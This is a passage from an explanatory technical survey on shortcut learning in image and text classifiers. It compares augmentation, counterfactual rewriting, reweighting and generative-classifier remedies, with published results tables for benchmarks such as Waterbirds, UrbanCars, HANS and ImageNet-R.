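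The *iScience* study compared trained networks that differed in many ways besides augmentation, so it cannot show how much augmentation contributed to the results. But its results make it unlikely that the usual training recipes, nearly all of which include some of the transformations described here, are enough to make networks process shape as humans do.

### Artificial and natural changes

An augmentation can improve ordinary test accuracy, resistance to artificial corruptions or resistance to natural changes, but improving one does not guarantee improving the others. ImageNet-C measures resistance to artificial corruptions, which a program adds to existing test pictures. Natural changes come from how people took, made or collected the pictures, for instance in another country, with another camera or with a pencil. A programmer can easily invent an augmentation that resembles an artificial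 corruption, but nobody can list in advance all the ways new photographs will differ.

Around 2020, researchers disagreed about how far success on artificial changes carried over to natural ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that such success often carried over little or not at all. Most techniques meant to make models more robust gave no protection against the natural changes in the study. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets. Hermann and colleagues cite the same concern about studies that test augmentation only on simple corruptions.

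*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) reports more favourable evidence. It introduced ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and tested several augmentations on it. One of them, DeepAugment, randomly alters the internal values of an image-processing network and then passes each photograph through it, producing odd but recognisable versions. Such augmentations improved accuracy on the renditions. They also helped with natural changes in texture and fine detail, but not with some other changes, such as photographs being taken in a different country. No method helped with every change.

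The two findings are compatible if augmentation protects against natural changes that resemble the edits made to training images. Colour distortion and noise make fine surface detail less reliable during training, and cartoons also lack much of that detail. But blurring images does not show the network what shopfronts look like on another continent.

CLIP, a model that matches images with text, lost much less accuracy under natural changes than earlier ImageNet models did. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, tested five possible reasons: the size of the training set, its diversity, the use of captions in training, the use of text at test time and the loss function. Diversity was the main cause, and the other four contributed little or nothing. CLIP's developers got this diversity by collecting pictures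 from across the internet, so the training set included differences that no one had to think of in advance.

These studies are several years old, and their models are out of date. Large, varied datasets have since become the normal starting point for image models, so the relevant comparison today is between training on such data with and without augmentation. More recent work has found that datasets of this size also contain shortcuts.

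### Traces of the camera

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied shortcuts that people cannot see. Cameras and software leave faint traces in a picture's pixels, which depend on factors such as the camera model, aperture and JPEG compression strength. These traces can predict what the picture shows. Among about 40 million captioned internet pictures, for example, those with captions about football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land, presumably because photographers stand further from a match.

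To find out whether networks use such traces, Stojnić and colleagues deliberately linked JPEG settings to ImageNet classes. They defined 22 settings, randomly assigned one to each class and recompressed the training pictures. Each picture got its class's setting with a probability that they varied from 0 to 100%, and otherwise got a random one. As the link grew stronger, a ResNet50 became more accurate on test pictures with the same link. Once the link was strong, the network also became clearly less accurate on the original test pictures.

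The network's internal representation also contained more information about resizing and camera make, although neither had any added link to the class. The network seems to have learned to respond to faint pixel traces in general. In a network trained on the original ImageNet, the early layers picked up these traces and the deeper layers partly discarded them, whereas the deeper layers of the network trained with a strong link kept them.

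A similar result held for camera settings in captioned pictures. The researchers drew three training sets of 6.4 million pictures each from the same collection, one with a stronger link between topic and camera settings, one with the natural link and one with a weaker link. CLIP-style networks trained on the set with the stronger link were the most affected by the type of camera and the worst at recognising content. A varied collection can therefore still contain a shortcut if photographers everywhere use similar settings for similar subjects. Using synthetic images did not remove the problem. A network trained on synthetic images, all saved at the same high JPEG quality, was about as sensitive to camera traces as one trained on photographs, perhaps because the image generator had learned to imitate them.

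Standard augmentations made networks less sensitive to the traces left by image processing and by the camera. Stojnić and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on the unaltered ImageNet, with RandAugment as the default augmentation. Removing any one of RandAugment's operations often made the network more sensitive to the traces. Adding blur made it less sensitive to processing such as JPEG compression, but had little effect on its sensitivity to the camera. Combining colour changes, blur and conversion to greyscale greatly reduced both sensitivities. DINOv2, a widely used image encoder whose developers trained it with those three edits, is among the least sensitive of the large models, though it still has some sensitivity.

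Mitigation through augmentation also improved accuracy under changed conditions, compared with a baseline that already included RandAugment.

| Test set | Before | With added augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C (artificial corruptions) | 44.2% | 45.0% |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 34.5% | 37.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 26.4% | 30.0% |

The gains were larger on pictures that people had made in a different way, such as drawings, than on images corrupted by software, so here at least the benefit extended beyond artificial changes. Some of the gain may not come from learning to ignore the camera's effects on an image, because drawings usually have little colour and a network trained on greyscale pictures has already seen something like them.

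Sensitivity to faint traces is sometimes useful. Stojnić and colleagues trained some networks on data in which JPEG setting was strongly linked to class, and these networks were noticeably better at telling generated images from real ones. For a detector of fake photographs, the traces are part of the core feature, so blurring them away in training would be a mistake.

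## Edits aimed at a known shortcut

When designers know or suspect that a model classifies cows by their pasture, they can edit the training images to target that shortcut. They build an edit that changes only the pasture, check that the labels are still correct, and train the model on the edited images. They then test it on images where relying on the shortcut would give the wrong answer. Repainting photographs in random styles is another such edit, aimed at texture.

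Software can help find shortcuts. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) search each training picture for the regions whose removal pushes the model most strongly towards a wrong class. They blur or smooth over those regions and train on the altered picture with its old label. If a model recognises a swan only by its head, blurring the head makes it learn to use the neck and wings. They report a gain of 18 percentage points for a version of CLIP on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings and other renditions. But the search finds any region the model relies on, including valid cues such as the swan's head, so someone still has to decide which cues are shortcuts.

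### How much of the background to change

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, argue that the obvious edit for a background shortcut, replacing the whole background at random, can remove too much. They study models that have to work in new "domains", or sources of data, such as a different camera or hospital. One example uses fixed cameras that photograph passing wildlife. They classify features by whether the features vary between domains and whether they predict the label in domains the model hasn't seen.

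| Example from the wildlife cameras | Varies between cameras | Predicts the species at new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| The animal's appearance | no | yes |
| The direction the animal faces | no | no |
| The habitat, such as savanna or forest | yes | yes |
| Whether the scene has two trees or three | yes | no |

Habitat is worth keeping because it helps identify the species at any camera. Wild elephants, for example, don't live in Guatemalan forests. Habitat also helps when the animal is blurred or partly hidden. The number of trees, however, is a shortcut. Pictures from one camera share nearly the same background, so a model can recognise the camera from its trees and guess the species usually photographed there. Across all possible cameras, the number of trees would be unrelated to the species, but the training set has only 243 cameras, too few for such coincidences to cancel out.

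A generic augmentation, such as mirroring, changes only features like the second row of the table. A "domain-invariant" augmentation randomises both the third and fourth rows, and a targeted one randomises only the fourth. Gao and colleagues compare the three in a linear regression with $D$ training domains and unlimited examples from each. Let $p$ be the number of features that vary between domains, and let $C$ be the error that a model adds by ignoring all of them, including the useful ones. The expected error beyond that of the best possible model is then

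- at least $C(1-D/p)$ with generic augmentation or none, if $D$ is smaller than $p$;
- exactly $C$ with domain-invariant augmentation, however many domains there are;
- at most an amount that shrinks roughly as $(\log D)/D$ with targeted augmentation, once $D$ is large enough compared with the number of useful features.

The simulations use 5 useful and 500 useless domain features. With the same settings and 200 domains, the formulas give an added error of at least $0.60C$ without augmentation and at most about $0.06C$ with targeted augmentation, because 200 domains are enough to estimate five weights but too few to estimate 505. Randomising all the domain features also removes the 500 useless ones, but the model then can't learn from the five useful ones.

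They tested this on three real datasets. For the wildlife cameras, they cut out each animal and pasted it onto a background from a camera that had also recorded that species, which roughly preserves the habitat. For microscope slides of possible tumours, they varied the stain colour, which differs between hospitals, and left cell shapes unchanged. For recordings of bird calls, they pasted each call onto another recording from the same region and varied the simulated microphone settings.

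The table gives scores on cameras, hospitals and microphones not used in training. The F1 score combines how many animals of a species the model finds with how often it is right when it names that species. The average F1 score counts every species equally.

| Training | Wildlife cameras (F1) | Tumour slides (accuracy) | Bird calls (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 65.2% | 27.8 |
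| Best generic augmentation | 33.3 | 75.3% | 31.8 |
| Backgrounds from anywhere | 34.7 | not tested | 33.7 |
| Targeted augmentation | 36.5 | 90.5% | 37.8 |

The slides gained most. The training data came from only three hospitals, and stain colour happened to correlate with tumours there. Three methods that penalise a network during training for treating hospitals differently scored between 62% and 65%, no better than ordinary training.

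Choosing backgrounds from anywhere did worse than choosing them selectively, as the theory predicts, but better than the best generic augmentation or none at all. Breaking the shortcut seems to have mattered more in this case than preserving the habitat. The selective edit doesn't break the shortcut completely, because each species still appears only against backgrounds from cameras that have photographed it.

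The gains were smaller when Gao and colleagues started from CLIP, a large pretrained model. Accuracy on slides from the new hospital was already 96.0% without augmentation, and varying the stain raised it to 97.1%. The wildlife score rose from 43.5 to 45.5. All these figures are averages over new domains, so they don't show how the models did on their worst group.

### Backgrounds from an image generator

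Pasting animals onto existing photographs limits the backgrounds to those someone has already photographed. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) generate new backgrounds instead. One program locates the object named by the label, and a second traces its outline. A diffusion model then repaints everything outside the outline according to a prompt such as "lake" or "forest". They make four versions of each training picture this way and keep the original label.

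They train a ResNet-50 on the versions in two stages. It first learns to match different versions of the same bird, much like the encoder that von Kügelgen and colleagues analysed. It then learns the labels, initially with equal weight on every group and later with GroupDRO, the worst-group objective that Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and two other photo collections in which the context varies. "Last layer retrained" means that engineers train a network normally, then refit only its final layer on a smaller set in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label.

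| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| GroupDRO | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| Last layer retrained | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
| Generated backgrounds, both stages | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

Generated backgrounds gave a clear advantage only on MetaShift. On the other two datasets, their lead over retraining the last layer was well within the variation between training runs. That retraining the last layer worked so well suggests that ordinary training had already taught the network to detect the birds, and that the final layer was giving the background too much weight.

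The generated pictures also did little by themselves. When Yadav and colleagues skipped the first stage and applied GroupDRO directly to the generated pictures, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.6%, slightly below the 91.6% for GroupDRO without them. They conclude that the pictures are more useful for teaching a network which differences to ignore than as extra training examples. Their method still needs group labels for both training and validation. They name the quality and diversity of the generated pictures as a limitation.

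### Rewriting text so that the label changes

Background and subject are harder to separate in a text. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) instead asked people to change the core feature and leave everything else alone. Editors had to reverse the verdict of a film review while keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The result is a counterfactual rewrite. The table compares one of their pairs with an invented label-preserving edit.

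| Version | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie. 3 stars" | negative |
| Label-preserving edit | one of the worst ever scenes in a war movie. 3 stars | negative |
| Counterfactual rewrite | "one of the wildest ever scenes in a sports movie. 8 stars" | positive |

The label-preserving edit changes the genre but not the verdict, and the rewrite changes the verdict but not the genre. Both weaken the link between genre and label. Suppose the word "horror" appears in 80 negative reviews and 20 positive ones. If editors rewrite all 100 to reverse the verdict but keep the word, the originals and rewrites together include 100 negative and 100 positive reviews with "horror", so the word no longer predicts the label. The editors can do this without knowing that "horror" was a shortcut, as long as they know what makes a review positive.

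Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear model on the original reviews, and it learned to treat "horror" as negative and "romantic" as positive. It also learned to associate neutral words such as "minutes" and "script" with a sentiment. These words stopped being predictive once the training set included the rewrites. The next table compares training sets of the same size, about 3,400 reviews, for a small recurrent network and for BERT, a pretrained language model. In the mixed sets, half the reviews are rewrites of the other half.

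| Model and training set | Original reviews | Rewritten reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, originals only | 80.4% | 59.6% | 65.9% | 55.3% | 78.0% |
| Recurrent network, mixed | 81.5% | 92.0% | 82.7% | 68.7% | 86.2% |
| BERT, originals only | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 79.3% | 85.3% |
| BERT, mixed | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 89.4% |

The large gains on rewritten reviews are weak evidence, because the same pool of editors wrote the training and test versions, and a model could learn their writing habits. BERT could tell a rewritten review from an original 77% of the time. The results on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are more convincing, because the editors did not write those texts. BERT gained between 3.6 and 5.1 points on them but lost 1.7 points on the original, unedited reviews.

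Each rewrite took about five minutes and cost $0.65, and the researchers rejected about 2% of the rewritten reviews after reading them. They also collected rewrites for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A second group of workers checked the new labels for these rewrites, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the inference data.

### When the rewrites cover too little

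Counterfactual rewriting can teach a model to ignore core features, because any feature the editors leave unchanged ends up equally common under both labels. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, illustrate this with a sentence about two children eating pizza. An editor can make the statement "The two children are eating" false by changing "eating" to "drinking". A model that sees only such pairs learns to compare verbs. The word "two" appears in both the true and the false version, so the model learns to ignore it and may then accept a statement about three children.

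They prove a version of this for a linear model whose shortcut and core features have equal total strength. If the edits change core features that account for less than about 77% of the core features' combined strength (measured by squared size), the model does worse than one trained without edits.

To test the effect on real text, Joshi and He sorted people's rewrites of inference examples by the type of change, such as inserting a phrase, replacing a word or adding "not". They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 1,400 examples at a time. The table compares training on insertions only with training on the same amount of ordinary data.

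| Training set | Test on insertions | Test on replaced words | Test on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Insertions and their originals | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |

The model improved on the kind of change it was trained on and got worse on the others. Broader edits transferred better. In a reading-comprehension task, training on word replacements also raised accuracy on changed quantities, from 61.0% to 70.8%. Joshi and He found that including more types of change, while keeping the training set the same size, raised accuracy on inference examples from another collection. They also report that the human rewrites for the inference task strengthened two existing shortcuts, word overlap and negation words.

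*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports a similarly negative result for inference. Rewrites improved performance on other datasets, but no more than a similar number of ordinary new examples did, and the rewrites could make models less robust on specially designed tests. There is little reason to produce rewrites if each takes as long as a new example.

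The favourable results for film reviews and the unfavourable ones for inference may both be right. A review usually expresses its opinion several times, so an editor has to change many of the core features to reverse it, whereas changing one word is often enough to reverse an inference. If this explanation is correct, looser rewrites should help, and there is some evidence that they do. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to reverse the sentiment of reviews with larger and more varied changes. Training on these rewrites improved accuracy on both familiar and new sources, and in some settings it worked better than training on the human rewrites.

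### Word overlap and the HANS test

Word overlap is a shortcut that designers of inference models can target directly. In MNLI, a large training collection, most sentence pairs with the answer "yes" share many words. HANS is a test made of pairs with high overlap, half of which have the answer "no", so a model that relied entirely on overlap would score 50%.

An edit for this shortcut has to change a sentence's meaning but keep its words. Swapping subject and object can do this. For example, "The nurse called the pilot" doesn't imply "The pilot called the nurse". Min and colleagues (2020) generated syntactic variants of training sentences to teach models this kind of distinction. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) cites that work as an example of adding synthetic examples that go against a shortcut. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller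 object that both this approach and reweighting mainly improve a model's final layer and leave the shortcut in its internal representations.

Their own method, interpolated learning, alters representations instead of sentences. A small model first learns the task, and the researchers treat the examples it gets wrong as the ones where the shortcut fails. For each other example $x_i$, they pick one of these exceptions, $x_j$, with the same label and train the main model on the blend

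$$z_i = (1-\lambda)\,f_{\text{enc}}(x_i) + \lambda\,f_{\text{enc}}(x_j),$$

where $f_{\text{enc}}$ turns a text into a list of numbers and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. Unlike in mixup, the label stays the same, and each blend contains some evidence from a case where the shortcut fails.

The table gives BERT's accuracy on MNLI and HANS, and on the minority group in CivilComments, a collection of online comments that models classify as toxic or not.

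| Method | MNLI, in-distribution | HANS | CivilComments, minority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.9% | 62.4% | 63.5% |
| GroupDRO | 84.3% | 72.5% | 69.5% |
| Last layer retrained | 84.4% | 72.3% | 69.8% |
| Interpolated learning | 84.6% | 75.6% | 73.9% |

Larger models relied on word overlap less but still benefited. T5-3B, with about 3 billion parameters, went from 78.9% to 84.5% on HANS. Korakakis and colleagues didn't include edited sentences in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether blending representations works better than rewriting text. All the models are also several generations old.

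### Remedies that leave the examples alone

Several of the methods in these comparisons change how much each example counts, which part of the network learns from it, or what the network has to predict, without altering the examples themselves. The choice often depends on what the designers know.

| Remedy | What the designers need |
|---|---|
| Targeted edit | A way to change the shortcut without changing useful features |
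| Counterfactual rewrite | People or software that can change the core feature |
| GroupDRO, or repeating rare examples | A record of the shortcut for every training example |
| Retraining the last layer | A record of the shortcut for a smaller set |
| Interpolated learning | A small model whose errors reveal where the shortcut fails |
| Generative classifier | No knowledge of the shortcut, but far more computation for each answer |

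Some shortcuts are easy to record but hard to edit. A hospital knows each patient's sex, but changing it in a chest X-ray without affecting signs of disease would be difficult. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) tested remedies for such shortcuts. In one task, a network had to detect fluid around the lungs, and the patient's sex predicted the diagnosis in 95% of the training images. In another, it had to find deposits under the retina in eye scans, and the shortcut was an artificial noise pattern.

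Their data-side remedy, rebalancing, repeats pictures from the rare combinations until the shortcut loses much of its predictive value. Their model-side remedies split the network's internal representation into one part for the disease and one for the shortcut, and penalise any statistical dependence between the two. The table shows AUROC on test sets in which the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer 95% of the time. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random picture with the disease higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 50%.

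| Training | Chest X-rays | Eye scans |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46% | 74% |
| Rebalancing | 84% | 90% |
| Penalty based on distance correlation | 49% | 88% |
| Rebalancing and that penalty | 85% | 98% |

Müller and Berens conclude that combining rebalancing with a penalty works best. For the X-rays, however, the combination was only one point better than rebalancing alone, less than the variation between runs. A different penalty, based on mutual information, reached 85% and 97% without any rebalancing. The penalties had a clearer effect on the representation. After rebalancing alone, a simple classifier could still predict the patient's sex from the part meant to encode disease with 67% accuracy, compared with 54% after the combination. Rebalancing only repeats existing pictures, so it can't add new variety as an edit can.

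Without a record of the shortcut, reweighting becomes much less reliable. One popular method, Just Train Twice, gives extra weight to examples a first model got wrong. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested it on Waterbirds with networks trained from scratch and tuned without information about the background. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 32.9%, compared with 32.2% for ordinary training.

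Their alternative is to change what the model learns to predict. An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of a label given a picture. A generative classifier learns how probable the picture is given each label and then applies Bayes' rule,

$$P(y \mid x) \propto P(x \mid y)\,P(y).$$

An ordinary classifier learns little more from most pictures once it can classify them confidently from the background. A generative classifier has to model the whole picture, so it also learns about the bird. Switching to a generative classifier raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 79.4%, and in-distribution accuracy from 88.8% to 96.8%. On the tumour slides, it raised accuracy at a new hospital from 78.3% to 90.8%. That is close to what Gao and colleagues achieved by varying the stain, though from a higher baseline.

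The method doesn't always work as well. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 53.3% to 61.4%, but in-distribution accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. In simulations with a linear model, the generative approach did not rely on the shortcut when the core feature varied little within each class, but it did worse than the ordinary approach on both kinds of test when the core feature varied a lot. Classifying each picture also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to evaluate the picture under every possible label several times, with different random noise. Li and colleagues consider this amount of computation impractical at present.

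## Uncovered shortcuts, wrong labels and other ways augmentation fails

A targeted edit can make a model ignore one shortcut but perform worse on some pictures, because most datasets contain several shortcuts. Edits can also damage the core feature, suit some classes but not others, or miss a shortcut that nobody knows about.

### Two shortcuts in one picture

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset for studying models that face two shortcuts at once. Each picture shows a car against a background, with another object to its right. The model must classify the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In training, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% stand next to an urban object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear with country backgrounds, such as forest roads, and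 country objects, such as cows, in the same proportions.

The two shortcuts are independent within each type of car, so both indicate the correct type in 90.25% of the training pictures, exactly one does in 9.5%, and neither does in 0.25%. In a training set of 8,000 pictures, that last group would contain only 20.

The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell below the in-distribution score when one or both shortcuts were misleading. CF+F is an augmentation that alters suspected shortcuts. GroupDRO, the worst-group objective from the Waterbirds experiments, needs a record of the shortcut for every training picture.

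| Training | In-distribution accuracy | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6% | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| CF+F | 96.8% | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 |
| GroupDRO, background recorded | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| GroupDRO, object recorded | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| GroupDRO, both recorded | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

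When GroupDRO was given labels for only one of the two shortcuts, the model relied less on that shortcut and more on the other. CutMix likewise reduced reliance on the object but greatly increased reliance on the background. Li and colleagues named this pattern after Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They also count CF+F as an example, but its background gap grew by only 0.7 points.

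The researchers found another shortcut in ImageNet itself. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, often with the name of a carton factory. When they put a similar watermark on every test picture, a ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. Versions of CLIP, which had trained on at least hundreds of millions of internet pictures, also became 12 to 16 points more accurate on cartons.

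Repainting pictures to remove texture seemed to make the watermark problem slightly worse. After the researchers retrained a network's last layer on repainted pictures, the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. But ImageNet's validation set has only 50 pictures per class, so the difference is three pictures. Most of the other increases on ImageNet were also small, so UrbanCars is the better evidence.

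To handle several known shortcuts at once, Li and colleagues trained a separate last layer for each kind of edit. They also trained a classifier that estimates which kind of change a new picture shows and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, this reduced the three gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The designers have to know what the shortcuts are, but they don't need to label them in individual pictures.

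### Why removing one shortcut can expose another

Alavi, whose *Peel, Don't Whack* supplied the log-odds weights for the cow example, explains the pattern with the same kind of model. Each feature adds its log-odds to a score if it points to the correct label and subtracts them if it points to the wrong one. The model is right when the total is positive. Coverage is the set of shortcuts that the edits vary, and a covered shortcut contributes nothing to the score.

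Suppose the core feature has a strength of 1.5, which means it is right about 82% of the time. Shortcuts A and B each have a strength of 2 and are right about 88% of the time. The table gives the scores for pictures in which the core feature indicates the correct label.

| Pictures | No edits | A varied | A and B varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts point the right way | +5.5 | +3.5 | +1.5 |
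| Only A misleads | +1.5 | +3.5 | +1.5 |
| Only B misleads | +1.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Both mislead | −2.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 |

Without edits, the model correctly classifies pictures in which only B misleads, because A cancels B and leaves the core feature to determine the answer. Once engineers vary A, the model ignores it, and the core feature is too weak to outweigh B, so the score on these pictures falls from +1.5 to −0.5. The worst group's score improves from −2.5 to −0.5, which is still wrong, so the model now fails on two groups instead of one.

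In general, covering a shortcut makes the model misclassify a group it had classified correctly if the shortcut favoured the correct label for that group and the group's score was positive but no larger than the shortcut's strength. Alavi proves that worst-group accuracy in this model never falls as coverage grows. The GroupDRO results fit this. When the researchers recorded only the background, the gap for misleading objects more than doubled, but the gap when both shortcuts were misleading shrank.

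Augmentation doesn't always have to cover every shortcut, because the model classifies every group correctly once the core feature is stronger than all the uncovered shortcuts combined. If B had a strength of 1 instead of 2, varying A alone would be enough. Engineers who can't vary everything should therefore start with the strongest shortcut.

Alavi tested the rule on a version of Waterbirds with a semi-transparent watermark as a second shortcut. In training, the background matched the bird in 95% of pictures and the watermark matched the bird in 90%. Alavi assembled the pictures from separate layers, so the background or watermark could be changed without altering the bird.

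| Shortcuts varied | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.5% |
| Watermark | 85.8% |
| Background | 93.4% |
| Both | 98.2% |

Worst-group accuracy rose with coverage, but individual groups lost accuracy, as predicted. Varying the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Varying the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading.

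A harder test used photographs of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each matched the label 95% of the time. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 99.2% accuracy in-distribution and 0% on its worst group. Alavi then trained networks with every combination of covered shortcuts and measured how accuracy changed in each group as coverage grew. Of the statistically significant changes, 97.6% were in the predicted direction. Accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average when the newly covered shortcut had matched the correct label and an uncovered one did not.

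One prediction was that covering more shortcuts would not affect groups in which only the already covered shortcuts were misleading, but accuracy in those groups fell by 8.5 points. The animals in these small pictures are hard to recognise, and even a network that ignored all four shortcuts would get only about 73% right. Alavi's explanation is that the remaining shortcuts, before they were covered, had helped the network answer correctly when it misread the animal.

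Varying some shortcuts during training also didn't make networks ignore shortcuts in general. Alavi added four new shortcuts to the original four but varied only the original four in training. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on pictures in which only the new shortcuts were misleading.

### Edits that change the correct answer

Even edits that cover every shortcut can fail if they damage the core feature. An image editor meant to replace a pasture might also turn the cow into a camel. Engineers usually have a program check the edits, but it will miss some of these errors. Each miss is called a false accept, an altered example that stays in training with its old label even though the edit changed the correct answer.

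Let $p$ be how often the core feature agrees with the label, and $\delta$ the share of edited examples that are false accepts. Each false accept reverses the core feature but not the label, so the core feature's reliability falls to $p-\delta(2p-1)$. The model gets every group right as long as this is higher than $r$, the reliability of a single shortcut as strong as all the uncovered ones together. The false-accept rate must therefore stay below

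$$\delta^* = \frac{p-r}{2p-1}.$$

With no uncovered shortcuts, $r$ is 0.5. The table gives the tolerance for a core feature that is right 90% of the time.

| Uncovered shortcuts | $r$ | Tolerance $\delta^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One with reliability 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.125 |
| One with reliability 0.8 and one with 0.6 | 0.857 | 0.054 |

The core feature only has to predict better than chance when augmentation covers every shortcut, but if one is left uncovered, the core feature has to stay more reliable than that shortcut and can tolerate much less error.

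This tolerance can disappear if the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut and the model fits them exactly. In the earlier two-number example, every cow was (1, 3) and every camel (−1, −3), and the second number was the shortcut. Suppose an edit meant for some other shortcut turns a cow into a camel but keeps the label "cow". The edited picture is (−1, 3), the same as a real camel whose shortcut has flipped, so any model that fits the mislabelled picture must call that camel a cow.

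In such a case, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin rule, which then puts all its weight on the shortcut. Any weight on the core feature would increase the margin for the normal cows but reduce it by the same amount for the mislabelled one. In Alavi's simulation, one false accept among 1,000 examples brought worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps, as soon as the model had fitted that example.

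This extreme result happens only if the uncovered shortcut is right in every training picture. One genuine exception gives the core feature some weight again. A penalty on large weights also restores some tolerance, because the model no longer fits every example exactly.

To test the effect on real photographs, Alavi replaced the bird in some of the edited Waterbirds pictures with a bird of the other type and kept the old label. With only the background varied, a false-accept rate of 5% cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. It fell to 47.2% when the network was also trained to fit the data exactly. With both shortcuts varied, worst-group accuracy was still 85.9% at a false-accept rate of 10%.

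That last figure rose to 96.9% when Alavi left out the consistency loss. This loss trains the network to ignore the bird if one version of a picture shows a waterbird and the other shows a landbird.

Alavi predicted tolerances of 10% with the background varied and 50% with both shortcuts varied, but accuracy broke down well below these levels. Only about 21% of the birds are waterbirds, and a model can gain accuracy by favouring the more common class, which leaves a smaller margin for error on the rarer one. Correcting for this imbalance lowers the predicted tolerances to 3% and 21%, close to where accuracy broke down. But Alavi derived the correction after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested on new data. With the cats and dogs, accuracy declined gradually as false accepts increased, without the threshold the theory predicts.

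As a remedy, Alavi proposes a procedure called PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn). It tests candidate edits on a trained model and keeps the kinds that change the model's output more than irrelevant edits do. It then checks a random sample of each kind for edits that change the correct answer, and retrains the model on the kinds that pass. On Waterbirds, the candidates included the bird swap as a trap. The check rejected it because all 50 sampled swaps had changed the correct answer. Without the check, worst-group accuracy was 85.6% instead of 98.2%.

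Checking 50 edits may not be enough. Even if all 50 are valid, the false-accept rate could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, above the 3% tolerated when only the background is varied. It would take about 100 valid edits in a row to rule out a rate above 3%.

### Exact and generated edits

PEEL's best results depend on exact edits, which are possible only because the datasets consist of separate layers. A variant also works with an image editor that follows written instructions. The next table compares worst-group accuracy with both kinds of edit on three layered datasets. It also includes Spawrious, which has no exact edits, and CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender.

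| Dataset | Ordinary training | Generated edits | Exact edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with watermark | 66.5% | 78.9% | 98.0% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 80.0% | 93.5% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 72.0% | 94.1% |
| Spawrious, easier version | 55.1% | 73.2% | – |
| Spawrious, harder version | 34.1% | 46.5% | – |
| CelebA | 44.8% | 42.8% | – |

Generated edits helped on five of the six datasets but did much worse than exact ones wherever Alavi could compare them. The edits often failed to change the shortcut. Only 14% to 43% of those that passed the check changed the background from one type to the other, so the network still learned the old association from many edited pictures. False accepts were not the main reason for the gap, since at most 0.3% of the generated edits damaged the object.

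Alavi trained a network to search for edits that would change the classifier's answers, and used CLIP to check that the correct label stayed the same. The network learned to paint over the object, and CLIP wrongly accepted 79% to 92% of those edits. Training on them never improved worst-group accuracy by more than chance variation.

These results need independent confirmation. The theory covers linear models with shortcuts that are independent given the label, and its predictions about deep networks were only partly right. Alavi discloses using generative AI to develop the theory, draft the proofs, design and run the experiments, write the code, interpret the results and draft the text. Another AI model reviewed the proofs, and programs carried out all the checks on edited pictures. Readers can verify the formulas for small cases by hand, but they would need to replicate the experiments to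 confirm the figures.

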